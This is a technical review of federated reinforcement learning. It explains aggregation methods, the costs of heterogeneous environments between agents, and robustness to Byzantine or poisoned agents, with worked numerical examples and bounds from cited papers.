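# Federated Reinforcement Learning with Differing and Corrupted Agents: Aggregation Methods and Open Problems

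## How agents learn together, and two ways they go wrong

Federated reinforcement learning lets many learners, called agents, improve a shared decision rule without pooling their experience. Each agent acts in its own copy of an environment, uses its experience to work out how the rule should change, and sends that change to a central server. The server combines the changes and sends the result back. Researchers have applied this method to tasks including robot navigation and autonomous driving. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, credits an early version to Zhuo and colleagues, who joined two agents that observed the same situations through different sensors.

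Federated reinforcement learning can go wrong in two ways. Agents may differ because they work in different environments or have gathered different experience, so the combined policy may suit none of them well. Some agents may also be faulty or hostile, which may make the combined policy worthless. Both problems appear at the server in the same way, as an update that differs from the others.

### Learning from reward

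Suppose a cleaning robot has two states, charged and flat. When charged, it can clean, which earns a reward of 4 and leaves the battery flat half the time, or it can wait, which earns nothing and leaves it charged. When flat, it can only recharge, which earns nothing and returns it to the charged state. This is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. Here γ = 1/2 to keep the arithmetic short, but in practice it is usually much closer to 1.

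A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always clean when charged" is one policy for the robot and "toss a coin" is another. To compare actions under a policy π, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard Q-function, the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards:

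$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big].$$

The best policy has its own Q-function, written Q\*, and anyone who has Q\* has the best policy too: in each state, take the action with the largest entry. The tool for finding Q\* is the Bellman optimality operator, which turns any table of guesses Q into a new table:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

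Each new entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, estimated from the old table. Q\* is the only table that the operator leaves unchanged. Starting the robot from a table of zeros gives the following.

| Applications of the operator | Clean (charged) | Wait (charged) | Recharge (flat) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
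| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Q\* | 6.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

The largest error at least halves each time, and a similar guarantee holds beyond this example. If we apply the operator to two different tables and subtract the results, the rewards cancel. The two maxima differ by at most the largest gap between the tables, averaging over next states cannot widen that gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. The operator is therefore a γ-contraction, meaning that each application reduces the largest difference between any two tables to at most γ times its previous value. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) shows that reaching accuracy ε takes at most 1/(1−γ) times the logarithm of the initial error over ε applications. The quantity 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon, appears in nearly every bound in this field.

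All of this presumes known transition probabilities. A learning agent sees only what happened after each action, so Q-learning, the standard method, swaps the expectation for one observed next state s′ and moves part of the way towards the result, with a step size η:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\,\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big).$$

The number of such observations that a method needs to reach accuracy ε is its sample complexity.

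Policy gradient methods skip the table. They write the policy as a formula with adjustable parameters θ, often a neural network, and estimate which way to move θ so that expected reward rises. The oldest estimator in common use is REINFORCE, which Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, write for a batch of B trajectories (records of the states and actions in one run) as

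$$g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\Big[\sum_{h}\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi_{\theta}(a^{k}_{h}\mid s^{k}_{h})\Big]\big[R(\tau_k)-b\big],$$

where R(τₖ) is the discounted reward of run k and b is a constant. Actions that preceded high reward become more likely. Suppose that the charged robot cleans with probability p = 1/(1+e^(−θ)), that θ starts at 0, so that p = 1/2, and that only one decision counts. With b = 0, a run in which the robot cleans gives the estimate (1−p)·4 = 2, and a run in which it waits gives 0. On average that is 1, exactly the slope of the expected reward 4p at θ = 0. No single run gives the right answer.

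### One federated round

With N agents, learning proceeds in rounds. The server broadcasts the current parameters θ. Agent i acts with that policy in its own environment, gathers a batch of trajectories and computes its own estimate gᵢ. It uploads gᵢ and keeps the trajectories. The server then applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns N reports into one. The plain rule is the average, which the literature calls FedAvg after its counterpart in federated supervised learning (learning from labelled examples):

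$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i.$$

The version for Q-functions has the same structure. In Chen and colleagues' algorithm, each agent takes several Q-learning steps on its own copy of the Q-table. The server then averages the N tables entry by entry and sends the result to every agent. Averaging less often reduces communication but gives the copies more time to diverge.

Agents may be unable to send their raw experience to a server because of limited bandwidth or confidentiality. Khodadadian, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning*, point to robots, cars and networked devices whose observations are too large to send over slow links. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, give the example of hospitals that want a policy for clinical decisions. Each has too few admissions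 to learn a good policy alone, and none may share its patients' records. Keeping trajectories local does not guarantee their privacy, because an adversary may infer something about them from the combined model. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this risk as an open problem.

### What an agent gains by joining

An estimate built from T independent samples typically has an error proportional to 1/√T. If N agents contribute T samples each, the error becomes proportional to 1/√(NT). *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) gives these rates for Q-learning by a single agent and by a federation of honest agents that share one environment. To reach an error of ε, an agent alone needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, while each agent in the federation needs on the order of 1/(Nε²). This reduction in samples per agent, by a factor of about N, is called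 linear speedup. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 requires 10,000 samples from one agent alone, or 100 samples from each of 100 agents.

A guarantee of linear speedup can be useless when its constants are large. Khodadadian and colleagues say they were the first to prove linear speedup for agents that learn from continuous trajectories and take several local steps between communication rounds. *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning* (Woo, Joshi and Chi, 2023) compares that guarantee with the best one for a single agent. The federated guarantee is better only when the number of agents, N, exceeds the order of |S|⁶|A|⁴/(1−γ)⁵, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, that comes to 1.6 trillion agents.

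Woo and colleagues reduced the requirement to about |S||A|/(N(1−γ)⁵ε²) samples per agent in the simplest setting, where a simulator lets each agent sample every action in every state. A single Q-learning agent needs |S||A|/((1−γ)⁴ε²), so the provable gain starts at roughly N = 1/(1−γ), or 100 agents when γ = 0.99. This threshold seems to come from the algorithm rather than the problem, because a later method by Salgia and Chi, which Chen and colleagues cite, removes the extra factor of 1/(1−γ).

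Chen and colleagues show that federated Q-learning with occasional averaging needs on the order of 1/(1−γ) averaging rounds, up to logarithmic factors, before extra agents improve its worst-case error rate at all. This is because each update takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. Agents working alone therefore all err in the same direction, and averaging cannot cancel an error they share.

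### Honest differences

In federated supervised learning, agents differ because their datasets differ. In federated reinforcement learning, their environments can differ, so the same action has different consequences for different agents, as *Beyond Easy Clients* observes. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studies agents with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities. Its examples are a drone that must fly in different winds and smart-home devices in families with different habits. If one cleaning robot works on thick carpet, where cleaning always drains the battery, its true Q\* entry for cleaning is 5.33 instead of 6.4. Both robots report correct values, but the average is wrong for both. The next section works out the effect of this error.

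Agents in identical environments can still differ in how they collect data. For example, a robot that always cleans learns nothing about waiting, while one that nearly always waits learns little about cleaning. Such differences can help. Earlier analyses required every agent to try every action in every state, but Woo and colleagues proved that the agents need only cover all the state–action pairs together. Plain averaging slows down when the agents' habits differ sharply, because it gives equal weight to what the robot that rarely cleaned learned about cleaning.

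Agents can also differ in how much data they have. Suppose that two robots behave alike, but one has cleaned 400 times and the other 4 times. Given correct values for the next states, a single observation of cleaning gives an estimate of either 7.2 or 5.6, depending on the battery, and the true value is the mean, 6.4. The first robot's estimate has a typical error of 0.04. The second robot's typical error is 0.4, ten times as large, although neither robot has misbehaved.

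### Corrupted agents, and why half is the limit

An honest agent's report may look unusual, but it is still an estimate of something true about that agent's environment, which a corrupted agent's report may not be. The corruption can come from a failing sensor, an error in clinical records or a deliberate attack. Researchers call all of these cases Byzantine, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Poisoning is deliberate corruption, in which an attacker spoils training through false updates, false data or an altered local environment. Fang and colleagues exclude attacks that alter the environment because they consider them impractical, but other researchers study them.

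The usual threat model assumes a strong attacker. Maity and Mitra let the corrupted agents know the environment, the honest agents' data and the algorithm, and send messages of any content and size. Since one attacker may control them all, they can also coordinate. Fan and colleagues add that an agent may be sound in one round and corrupted in the next, and that the server has no record of past behaviour. Researchers assume such a strong attacker because a defence proved against it also holds against random faults and weaker attackers, such as one who sees only the updates of the agents they control. The model still assumes that the f corrupted agents make up a share α = f/N below one half, and that the server is honest. Trusting the server is a large assumption. Jordan and Fan (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*,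 call the trusted server a single point of failure and replace it with a protocol by which the agents reach agreement among themselves.

No aggregation rule can guarantee an accurate estimate when half the agents are corrupted. Suppose five of ten agents are corrupted, and the quantity being estimated is either 1 or −1. The honest agents report the true value and the corrupted agents report the other one. The server receives five reports of each value whichever is true, so any rule that depends only on the reports must give the same answer in both cases, and that answer must be wrong by at least 1 in one of them. The same argument holds for any larger number in place of 1, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

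To get around this limit, the server needs information from outside the agents' reports. Because any client could be malicious, *FLTrust* (2020), a defence for federated supervised learning, gives the server a small dataset of its own for judging what clients send. Fan and colleagues also have the server sample some trajectories itself, but their guarantee still assumes α < 1/2.

An honest majority across the whole federation may not be enough either. Maity and Mitra point out that if only corrupted agents ever visit some state–action pair, no agent can learn its value, so they require an honest majority among the agents that visit each pair. If 10 of 100 agents are corrupted, α = 0.1 for the whole federation. But if only 12 agents ever reach some part of the state space, and all 10 corrupted agents are among them, the corrupted fraction there is 83%.

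### What goes wrong under a plain average

The average fails even when α is far below one half. Suppose ten cleaning robots estimate the policy gradient from large batches, so that each honest robot reports a value very close to the true one, 1. If nine report 1 and one reports −100, the average is (9 − 100)/10 = −9.1. The server then lowers θ when it should have raised it, and the step is about nine times too large. Because the size of a report is unbounded, a single agent can move the average to any value. The median of the same ten reports is still 1, and the robust rules in a later section start from the median.

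A bad round is harder to repair in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because the policy produces the next data. In supervised learning, the data would still be there, and the next correct gradients would point back towards the right answer. Here, with step size 1, the bad round takes θ from 0 to −9.1, and the robots now clean only about once in 9,000 decisions, so they rarely see the reward that would correct them. The true gradient has fallen from 1 to about 0.0004. Even if all ten robots report it correctly from then on, θ needs about 2,200 rounds to return to 0. Expected reward is not a concave function of the parameters, so guarantees for policy gradients, including that of Fan and colleagues, typically ensure only that training reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, and the robots' policy after the bad round is already at such a point.

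Samples along a trajectory also depend on one another, since what a robot sees now depends on where it was a moment ago. A thousand consecutive steps can therefore contain much less information than a thousand independent samples, and error bounds that assume independence do not automatically apply. Maity and Mitra write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work on robust distributed learning had dealt with such time-correlated data.

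Exploration adds a further difficulty, the one that matters most for telling honest agents from corrupted ones. How often an agent visits a given state–action pair depends partly on chance, so even agents with the same environment and policy send reports of uneven quality. Maity and Mitra warn that honest estimates may look quite different from one another to the server. Policy gradient estimates also vary. The single-run estimates above were 2 or 0 when the true value was 1. The server could spot a false report of −100 among such estimates, but not a false report of 0. Fan and colleagues note that attacks that exploit this variation have defeated conventional robust methods.

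Researchers have developed five main approaches to these problems. Averaging methods combine what agents learn into one shared policy, accept honest differences between agents, and try to bound the error those differences cause. Methods with separate or reweighted policies let agents keep part of what they learn local, or give some reports more weight than others. Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a median, a trimmed mean or a filter, so that a minority of agents cannot shift the result far. Noise reduction has each agent average more of its own experience before it reports, which brings honest reports closer together and makes false ones easier to detect. Voting and checking methods either train several policies on separate groups of agents and have them vote on each action, or test an update before the server relies on it.

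## Averaging into one shared policy, and what honest differences cost

Suppose two agents each choose once between two actions. Action A gives agent 1 a reward of 1 and agent 2 nothing. Action B gives agent 1 nothing and agent 2 a reward of 0.8. If both agents must follow the same policy, the best they can do is always choose A, for an average reward of 0.5 per agent. If each follows its own policy, the average can reach 0.9. Neither more samples nor a better algorithm would reduce this gap of 0.4, because it comes from requiring the agents to share a policy.

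Methods that average into one policy accept this price. Jin and colleagues define their goal as the policy that maximises the agents' average reward,

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i(\pi),$$

where Jᵢ(π) is the expected discounted reward of π in agent i's environment.

A shared policy is useful because often nobody knows in advance which environment it will face. A new smart-home device, for example, has to work in a household that has not yet supplied any data. *Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cars that learn in different cities and need one policy that avoids collisions in all of them.

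Even an agent that knows which environment it is in may have too little data to learn that environment alone. If each agent has 100 samples, joining 99 others cuts the sampling error from about 0.1 to about 0.01, ignoring constants, so sharing helps as long as the differences between environments add less than 0.09 to the error. The rewards in the example above are a harsh case because the agents need opposite actions. If action A gave agent 2 a reward of 0.7 instead of 0, always choosing A would give an average reward of 0.85, only 0.05 less than without sharing.

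An average can hide unequal rewards, though. In the original example, agent 2 earns nothing when the policy always chooses A. A policy that chooses A with probability 4/9 would give each agent 0.44, and the average would fall by only 0.06. Jin and colleagues say they want a policy that performs uniformly well across environments, but always choosing A scores higher on their objective.

### When the same action leads to different places

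The two agents above differ only in their rewards. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) shows that this case is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning in a single environment with the average rewards, here 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. Some deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state, is therefore optimal.

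This no longer holds when transitions differ. Suppose a robot starts in a room with two doors and earns 10 at every step once it is outside. Only the left door opens for agent 1, and only the right door opens for agent 2. A robot that tries a locked door stays in the room and can try again. With γ = 0.9, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 90 | 0 | 45 |
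| Toss a coin at every step | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Left first, then right if that fails | 90 | 81 | 85.5 |
| A separate policy for each agent | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The coin toss beats both deterministic policies. Trying left and then right does better still, but it requires remembering what happened earlier, because the robot is in the same state both times. Labbi and colleagues prove that both improvements are possible, and conclude that federated Q-learning, which produces deterministic policies, is suboptimal in such cases. They choose policies that can randomise but have no memory, because history-dependent policies are too complex to use in practice.

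Jin and colleagues prove that the best shared policy can also depend on where the agents start, whereas a single environment always has a policy that is best from every starting point. Suppose starting point X leads agent 1 to a junction but takes agent 2 elsewhere, while starting point Y does the opposite. At the junction, the shared policy should then make the choice that is best for agent 1 if runs begin at X, and the one that is best for agent 2 if they begin at Y.

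### QAvg and PAvg

Jin and colleagues propose two algorithms. QAvg applies the periodic averaging of Q-tables described in the previous section to agents in different environments. In PAvg, each agent keeps a table of action probabilities instead of a Q-table. The agent moves the probabilities along the gradient of its own expected reward, adjusts them to keep them valid, and repeats this several times before the server averages the tables.

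The analysis of QAvg uses an imaginary environment whose transition probabilities are the averages of the agents' own. If the agents average after every step, each update is exactly the one an agent in the imaginary environment would make. With H local steps between averages and a suitably shrinking step size, the Q-table still converges to the imaginary environment's Q\*, and after t steps the error is at most of order H/((1−γ)³(t+H)).

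That table is useful only if the imaginary environment resembles the real ones. Jin and colleagues measure the differences by κ₁, which adds up, over all agents and next states, how far each agent's transition probabilities are from the average, in the worst state and under the worst policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that for every policy

$$\big|\,\text{average value across the agents}-\text{value in the imaginary environment}\,\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\kappa_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

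The bound is proportional to κ₁ and grows with the square of the effective horizon, because small differences in where each step leads compound over a long run. No value can exceed 1/(1−γ), so the bound is informative only when κ₁ is below (1−γ)/γ. This threshold is about 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. κ₁ is a sum over agents, so it tends to grow with N, but the same argument works with the mean over agents instead.

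The two-door example shows that the imaginary environment can be misleading. Each door in that environment opens half the time, so every policy is worth 82. QAvg's table therefore gives both doors the same value, but a robot that breaks the tie by always going left actually earns 45 on average. The example also contradicts a lemma by Jin and colleagues, which states that a policy's average value across the agents is never below its value in the imaginary environment. The two-sided bound above doesn't depend on that lemma. Without it, though, the policy that QAvg learns may fall short of the best shared policy by up to twice the bound, because the imaginary environment may give too high a value for the learned policy and too low a value for the best one.

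PAvg can represent the coin toss. Within t iterations, it is guaranteed to find a policy whose value is within a constant times (κ₂ + 1/√t) of the best shared policy's value, where κ₂ is the average distance between an agent's gradient and the mean gradient. The analyses of both algorithms assume exact transition probabilities, so neither guarantee bounds the number of samples an agent needs.

### Drift between averages

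Agents take several local steps between averages to save communication, during which each one moves towards the answer for its own environment. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step when it is up and loses 1 per step when it is down. Agent 1's machine never changes state, and agent 2's switches at every step. There is only one action, and the discount factor γ is 1/2. Being up is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 to agent 1, and 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − … = 2/3 to agent 2. In the average of the two environments, the next state is equally likely to be up or down, so the expected future reward is zero and being up is worth 1.

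If the agents start with estimates of 0 and use a step size of 0.1, the error relative to that value of 1 changes as follows.

| Steps per agent | Error, averaging every step | Error, averaging every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.11 |

With ten local steps, the error falls and then rises again, because the estimate climbs from 0, passes the correct value and settles at 1.11. Wang, Yang and Su (2024), in *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments*, saw the same two phases when they trained 20 agents on randomly generated 5 × 5 mazes. Unless the step size was very small, the error dropped quickly, rose again and then levelled off. They conjecture that the starting error dominates the early phase and drift dominates the later one. Using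 a different step size in each phase speeds up learning if one can estimate when the first phase ends.

Their theory covers the setting in which a simulator gives each agent one sample of every state–action pair at every step. They define κ as the largest difference between an agent's probability of any single next state and the average probability. After T steps with step size η and H local steps between averages, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at most

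$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\,e^{-\frac12\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\eta T}}+\eta\,(H-1)\,\kappa+\sqrt{\eta/N}\,\Big].$$

The exponential term is what remains of the starting error, η(H−1)κ is the drift, and √(η/N) is the sampling noise. Adding agents reduces only the noise. The drift disappears when H = 1. A smaller step size also shrinks the drift, but it makes the starting error fade more slowly.

Whether drift matters depends on whether it exceeds the noise. Wang and colleagues find that a federation keeps its linear speedup as long as N(H−1) stays below a threshold of order

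$$\frac{1}{\kappa\,\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With κ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 10,000, so 100 agents could take about 100 local steps each. With 1,000 agents the limit would be about 10 steps each, because more agents mean less noise, which makes the drift noticeable after fewer steps. Below the threshold, each agent needs about |S||A|/(N(1−γ)⁵ε²) samples, the same as when all environments are identical. Above it, each needs about κ|S||A|H/((1−γ)³ε), which grows with every additional local step and does not depend on N, so adding agents no longer reduces the number of samples each one needs.

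Wang and colleagues also show that a sharper analysis could not remove the slowdown. Using the two environments from the machine example, one that never changes state and one that always switches, they prove that for a wide range of constant step sizes the error cannot fall faster than a constant times H/((1−γ)T). Transitions in both environments are deterministic, so sampling noise does not cause the slowdown. Eventually, averaging after every H local steps requires about H times as many samples as averaging after each one. Before that happens, agents can still communicate much less often. If H grows in proportion to √T, the error still falls at the usual rate of about 1/√T, while the number of averaging rounds falls from T to about √T.

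All these errors measure the distance from the average environment's Q\*, which is not the average value the agents get in their own environments. In the machine example, having the machine up is worth 4/3 on average across the agents, so the drift from 1 to 1.11 moves the estimate towards that average. An error of zero therefore does not show that the federation has found the best shared policy.

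### Learning while the policy changes

Q-learning can evaluate the best next action even if the agent takes a different one. SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, instead uses the next action the agent takes. It estimates the value of the current policy, shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates, and repeats. In Zhang and colleagues' FedSARSA, each agent does this locally and the server periodically averages the results. Each agent learns the weights for a weighted sum of state and action features rather than a table of values, so the method also works when there are too many states to list.

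Drift does more harm here because each agent's policy drifts along with its estimates, and the policy determines what data the agent collects next. Zhang and colleagues use two quantities to measure how much the environments differ. κ_P is the largest total difference between two agents' transition probabilities for the same action, and κ_R is the largest difference between their rewards as a fraction of the maximum reward. They prove that with a constant step size, the shared solution moves exponentially fast into a region around the agents' own optimal solutions, and that this region shrinks as N grows. With a decreasing step size, they obtain linear speedup. In both cases, part of the error is proportional to κ_P and κ_R, and Wang and colleagues point out that more samples do not remove it.

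FedSARSA's result has to be close to optimal for every agent, which is a stricter goal than a good average. This is possible only when the environments are similar. In the payment example κ_R is 1, the largest value it can take, and no shared policy earns both agents close to what each could earn alone. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the policy changes only slightly when the estimates change slightly. This rules out always taking the action with the highest estimate, because when two estimates are nearly equal, a slight change in either can switch the policy completely.

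### Different habits in one environment

If the agents are in the same environment and differ only in how they explore it, sharing has no such drawback. Every agent estimates the same Q\*, so the differences between their reports are noise that a better average can remove.

In the previous section's example, the cleaning robot with 400 cleanings had an estimate with a typical error of 0.04, and the robot with 4 cleanings had one with a typical error of 0.4. The plain average of these estimates has a typical error of 0.2, five times that of the first robot's estimate alone. If the server weights each estimate by its number of visits, the typical error is just under 0.04.

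Woo and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that gives more weight, entry by entry, to the agents that have updated an entry more often. Let μ be the average rate at which agents visit the state–action pair that they visit least. With equal weights, each agent needs about

$$\frac{C}{N\mu(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, where C is the largest ratio of one agent's visit rate for a pair to the average visit rate for that pair. C is 1 when all agents behave alike. With visit-based weights, C drops out of the formula, and the federation learns as if the server had all the trajectories in one place.

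Suppose that only one of ten agents ever reaches a certain state-action pair, and does so in 10% of its steps. The average visit rate is then 1%, and C is at least 10, so equal weighting may need ten times as many samples as weighting by visits. The other nine agents have no evidence about that pair, but they help learn the rest of the table, which the one that reaches it might never visit. Weighting by visits relies on honest reporting, because the server never receives the trajectories and so cannot check the visit counts.

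Weighting by visits would not have helped the two-door robots, because even if each robot knew its own doors perfectly, the average would still not match any real building.

### Correcting the drift

Agents can also correct drift while it happens. Zhu, Heath and Mitra (2024), in *Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, propose a policy gradient method, Fast-FedPG, in which each agent remembers the direction that the whole federation wanted to take at the start of the round. Let θ̄ be the shared parameters at that point, gᵢ agent i's gradient estimate and g the average of all the agents' estimates. At each local step, agent i updates its own parameters θᵢ by

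$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\eta\big(g_i(\theta_i)-g_i(\bar\theta)+g(\bar\theta)\big).$$

The agent follows the federation's direction g(θ̄) and adjusts it only by how much its own gradient has changed since the round began.

To see why this helps, suppose that agent 1's expected reward has slope −θ, so its best setting is 0, and agent 2's has slope 3(1−θ), so its best setting is 1. The average reward peaks at θ = 3/4. If each agent reaches its own best setting before the server averages, the result is 1/2, and later rounds give 1/2 again. Now suppose a round with the correction starts at 3/4. Agent 1's own slope there is −3/4 and the average slope is 0, so its corrected direction is −3/4 + 3/4 + 0 = 0. It stays where it is, and so does agent 2. The correction requires more communication, since each agent must upload a gradient as well as its change in parameters in every round.

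Zhu and colleagues prove their main result for agents with identical transitions and different rewards. As in the payment example, the average gradient is then exactly the gradient of a single environment with the average rewards. They also assume gradient domination, which means that one positive constant μ (unrelated to the visit rate above) satisfies

$$\mu\,\big(J(\theta^*)-J(\theta)\big)\le\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

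where θ\* is the best shared setting. Under this condition the gradient can vanish only at the best policy, so following it uphill cannot end anywhere worse. After T trajectories per agent, the expected shortfall from the best shared policy is then of order 1/(NT), up to logarithms. To reach accuracy ε, each agent needs about 1/(Nε) trajectories, an N-fold speedup with no remaining error from heterogeneity.

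The theorem guarantees the speedup only after a number of rounds on the order of NH, which is 1,000 for 100 agents with 10 local steps each. "No heterogeneity bias" here means only that the method converges to the best shared policy. In the payment example, that policy earns 0.5 on average, so the agents still lose an average of 0.4 by sharing it.

When transitions differ or gradient domination fails, Zhu and colleagues guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The average squared gradient falls as 1/√(NT), so each of the N agents still needs N times fewer trajectories to reach a given accuracy. However, the result requires at least N³H³ rounds, where H is the number of local steps, or a billion rounds for 100 agents and 10 local steps.

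### Where gradient domination fails

For softmax policies, the usual way to turn parameters into action probabilities, a single constant μ fails even with one agent. The cleaning robot in the previous section had an expected reward of 4/(1+e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the squared gradient was 1 and the shortfall 2, so μ could be at most 1/2. After the corrupted update took θ to −9.1, the squared gradient was about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the shortfall nearly 4, so μ could be at most 5 × 10⁻⁸. This limit approaches zero as θ falls further, so no positive constant works for every θ. Labbi and colleagues start from a weaker inequality that does hold for a single agent, with a coefficient that depends on θ and shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to take the best action.

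When agents' transitions differ, the average objective can lose even this weaker property. Suppose two agents earn 1 at every step until their run ends. For agent 1, going left continues the run and going right ends it, and for agent 2 the reverse is true. If the shared policy goes left with probability p, the average value is

$$\frac12\Big[\frac{1}{1-\gamma p}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}\Big].$$

With γ = 0.9, always going left earns 5.5 on average, and so does always going right. Tossing a coin (p = 1/2) earns 1.8, less than any other p. Yet the average gradient there is zero, because each agent's own gradient points toward its better direction and, by symmetry, these gradients cancel.

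Labbi and colleagues prove the failure for a related objective that adds a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation). They construct two agents with different transitions and plot the average objective. With their numbers, their formula has a peak of about 4.9 where the agents almost never take the first action, a lower peak of about 4.1 where they almost always take it, and a valley of about 3.8 in between. A gradient-following algorithm could stop at the lower peak.

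The workaround is to apply the inequality to each agent separately. Let ζ be the largest distance between any agent's gradient and the average gradient. When the average gradient is close to zero, each agent's own gradient is at most about ζ. The single-agent inequality then implies that each agent falls short of its own optimum by at most about ζ/√μ, where μ is now a lower bound on the agents' constants during training. The method converges to within this distance of the average of the agents' separate optima, with linear speedup until it reaches that floor.

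Without the randomness bonus, each agent needs on the order of 1/(Nε³) trajectories, and the proof must assume that μ stays positive throughout training. With the bonus, the requirement falls to about 1/(Nε), and the server raises any action probability that becomes too small. This keeps μ positive without an assumption, but the guaranteed value is tiny. Labbi and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with eight reachable cells, γ = 0.95 and a bonus weight of 0.05. For those settings, their formula gives a minimum action probability of about e^(−1,000,000). The error floor is proportional to κ_P² and κ_R² divided by μ, and μ contains the square of that probability, so the bound is too large to be useful if the agents differ at all.

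The method did much better in the experiments than this bound suggests. In tests with 2, 10 and 50 agents whose transitions were 30% agent-specific, it converged in fewer rounds when there were more agents. Policy gradients also beat federated Q-learning when two types of agent needed opposite actions, but Labbi and colleagues built that test much like the two-door example, where a deterministic policy is certain to do badly. Each result averages only four runs.

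The theorems of Zhu and colleagues and of Labbi and colleagues are consistent. Fast-FedPG's fast rate applies when only rewards differ, and Labbi and colleagues agree that this case reduces to a single environment. When transitions differ, Labbi and colleagues show that gradient domination can fail, and Zhu and colleagues claim only convergence to a stationary point. In the left–right example, that point could be the coin toss, which is the worst policy available.

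They also measure success differently. Zhu and colleagues compare the result with the best shared policy, while Labbi and colleagues compare it with what the agents would earn under separate policies. If both methods settled on action A in the payment example, Zhu and colleagues would report no error and Labbi and colleagues would report an error of 0.4. The uniform constant μ does rule out applying Fast-FedPG's fast rate to ordinary softmax policies, even when the agents' transitions are identical.

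No result here guarantees that a drift-corrected method finds the best shared policy when transitions differ. Labbi and colleagues leave drift correction to future work. Even a method that found the best shared policy would earn only 0.5 in the payment example. The agents would need different policies to recover the remaining 0.4.

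## Separate or reweighted policies for agents that differ

Agents that train entirely separate policies don't have to compromise, but they may need more samples than if they shared. Researchers have therefore explored intermediate approaches, in which agents share only the part of the model that suits all of them or the server gives some agents more weight than others. The federation can also keep a single policy but optimize it for the environment where it performs worst instead of for average performance.

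### Shared features and local weights

Besides QAvg and PAvg, Jin and colleagues proposed a heuristic in which each agent represents its environment with a short vector. The agents share the rest of the neural network, which can output different actions for agents with different vectors.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Linear Speedup of Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning with Shared Representations*, analyse a related method, PFedTD-Rep. Each agent estimates the value of a state, meaning the expected discounted reward from that state onwards under the agent's own policy, as a weighted sum of d features:

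$$V_i(s)\approx\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Phi_j(s)\,w_{ij}.$$

All agents share the features Φ, but agent i does not share its weights wᵢ. For example, being near a charger may be worth a lot to a robot with a weak battery and little to one with a strong battery. The robots can learn together to recognise that a charger is near, while each learns on its own how much that is worth.

Learning uses the temporal-difference error, the gap between an agent's estimate for a state and what it sees one step later:

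$$\delta=r+\gamma V_i(s')-V_i(s).$$

In each round, agent i first takes H steps on its weights with the features fixed, adding a multiple of δΦ(s) to wᵢ each time. It then takes one step on the features, adding a multiple of δwᵢ to Φ(s), and uploads the result. The server averages the agents' features equally.

The features have to change more slowly than the weights, because an agent can judge a feature only after fitting its weights to it. The step size in round t is therefore proportional to (t+2)^(−5/6) for the weights and to 1/(t+2) for the features. The ratio of the feature step to the weight step shrinks slowly, taking about two million rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial value.

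Xiong and colleagues' theorem bounds the squared error after m rounds at order 1/(Nm)^(2/3). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about 1/(Nε³) rounds. This is a linear speedup in the number of agents, N, but the number of rounds grows faster as ε shrinks than the 1/(Nε²) samples per agent needed when all agents share one environment.

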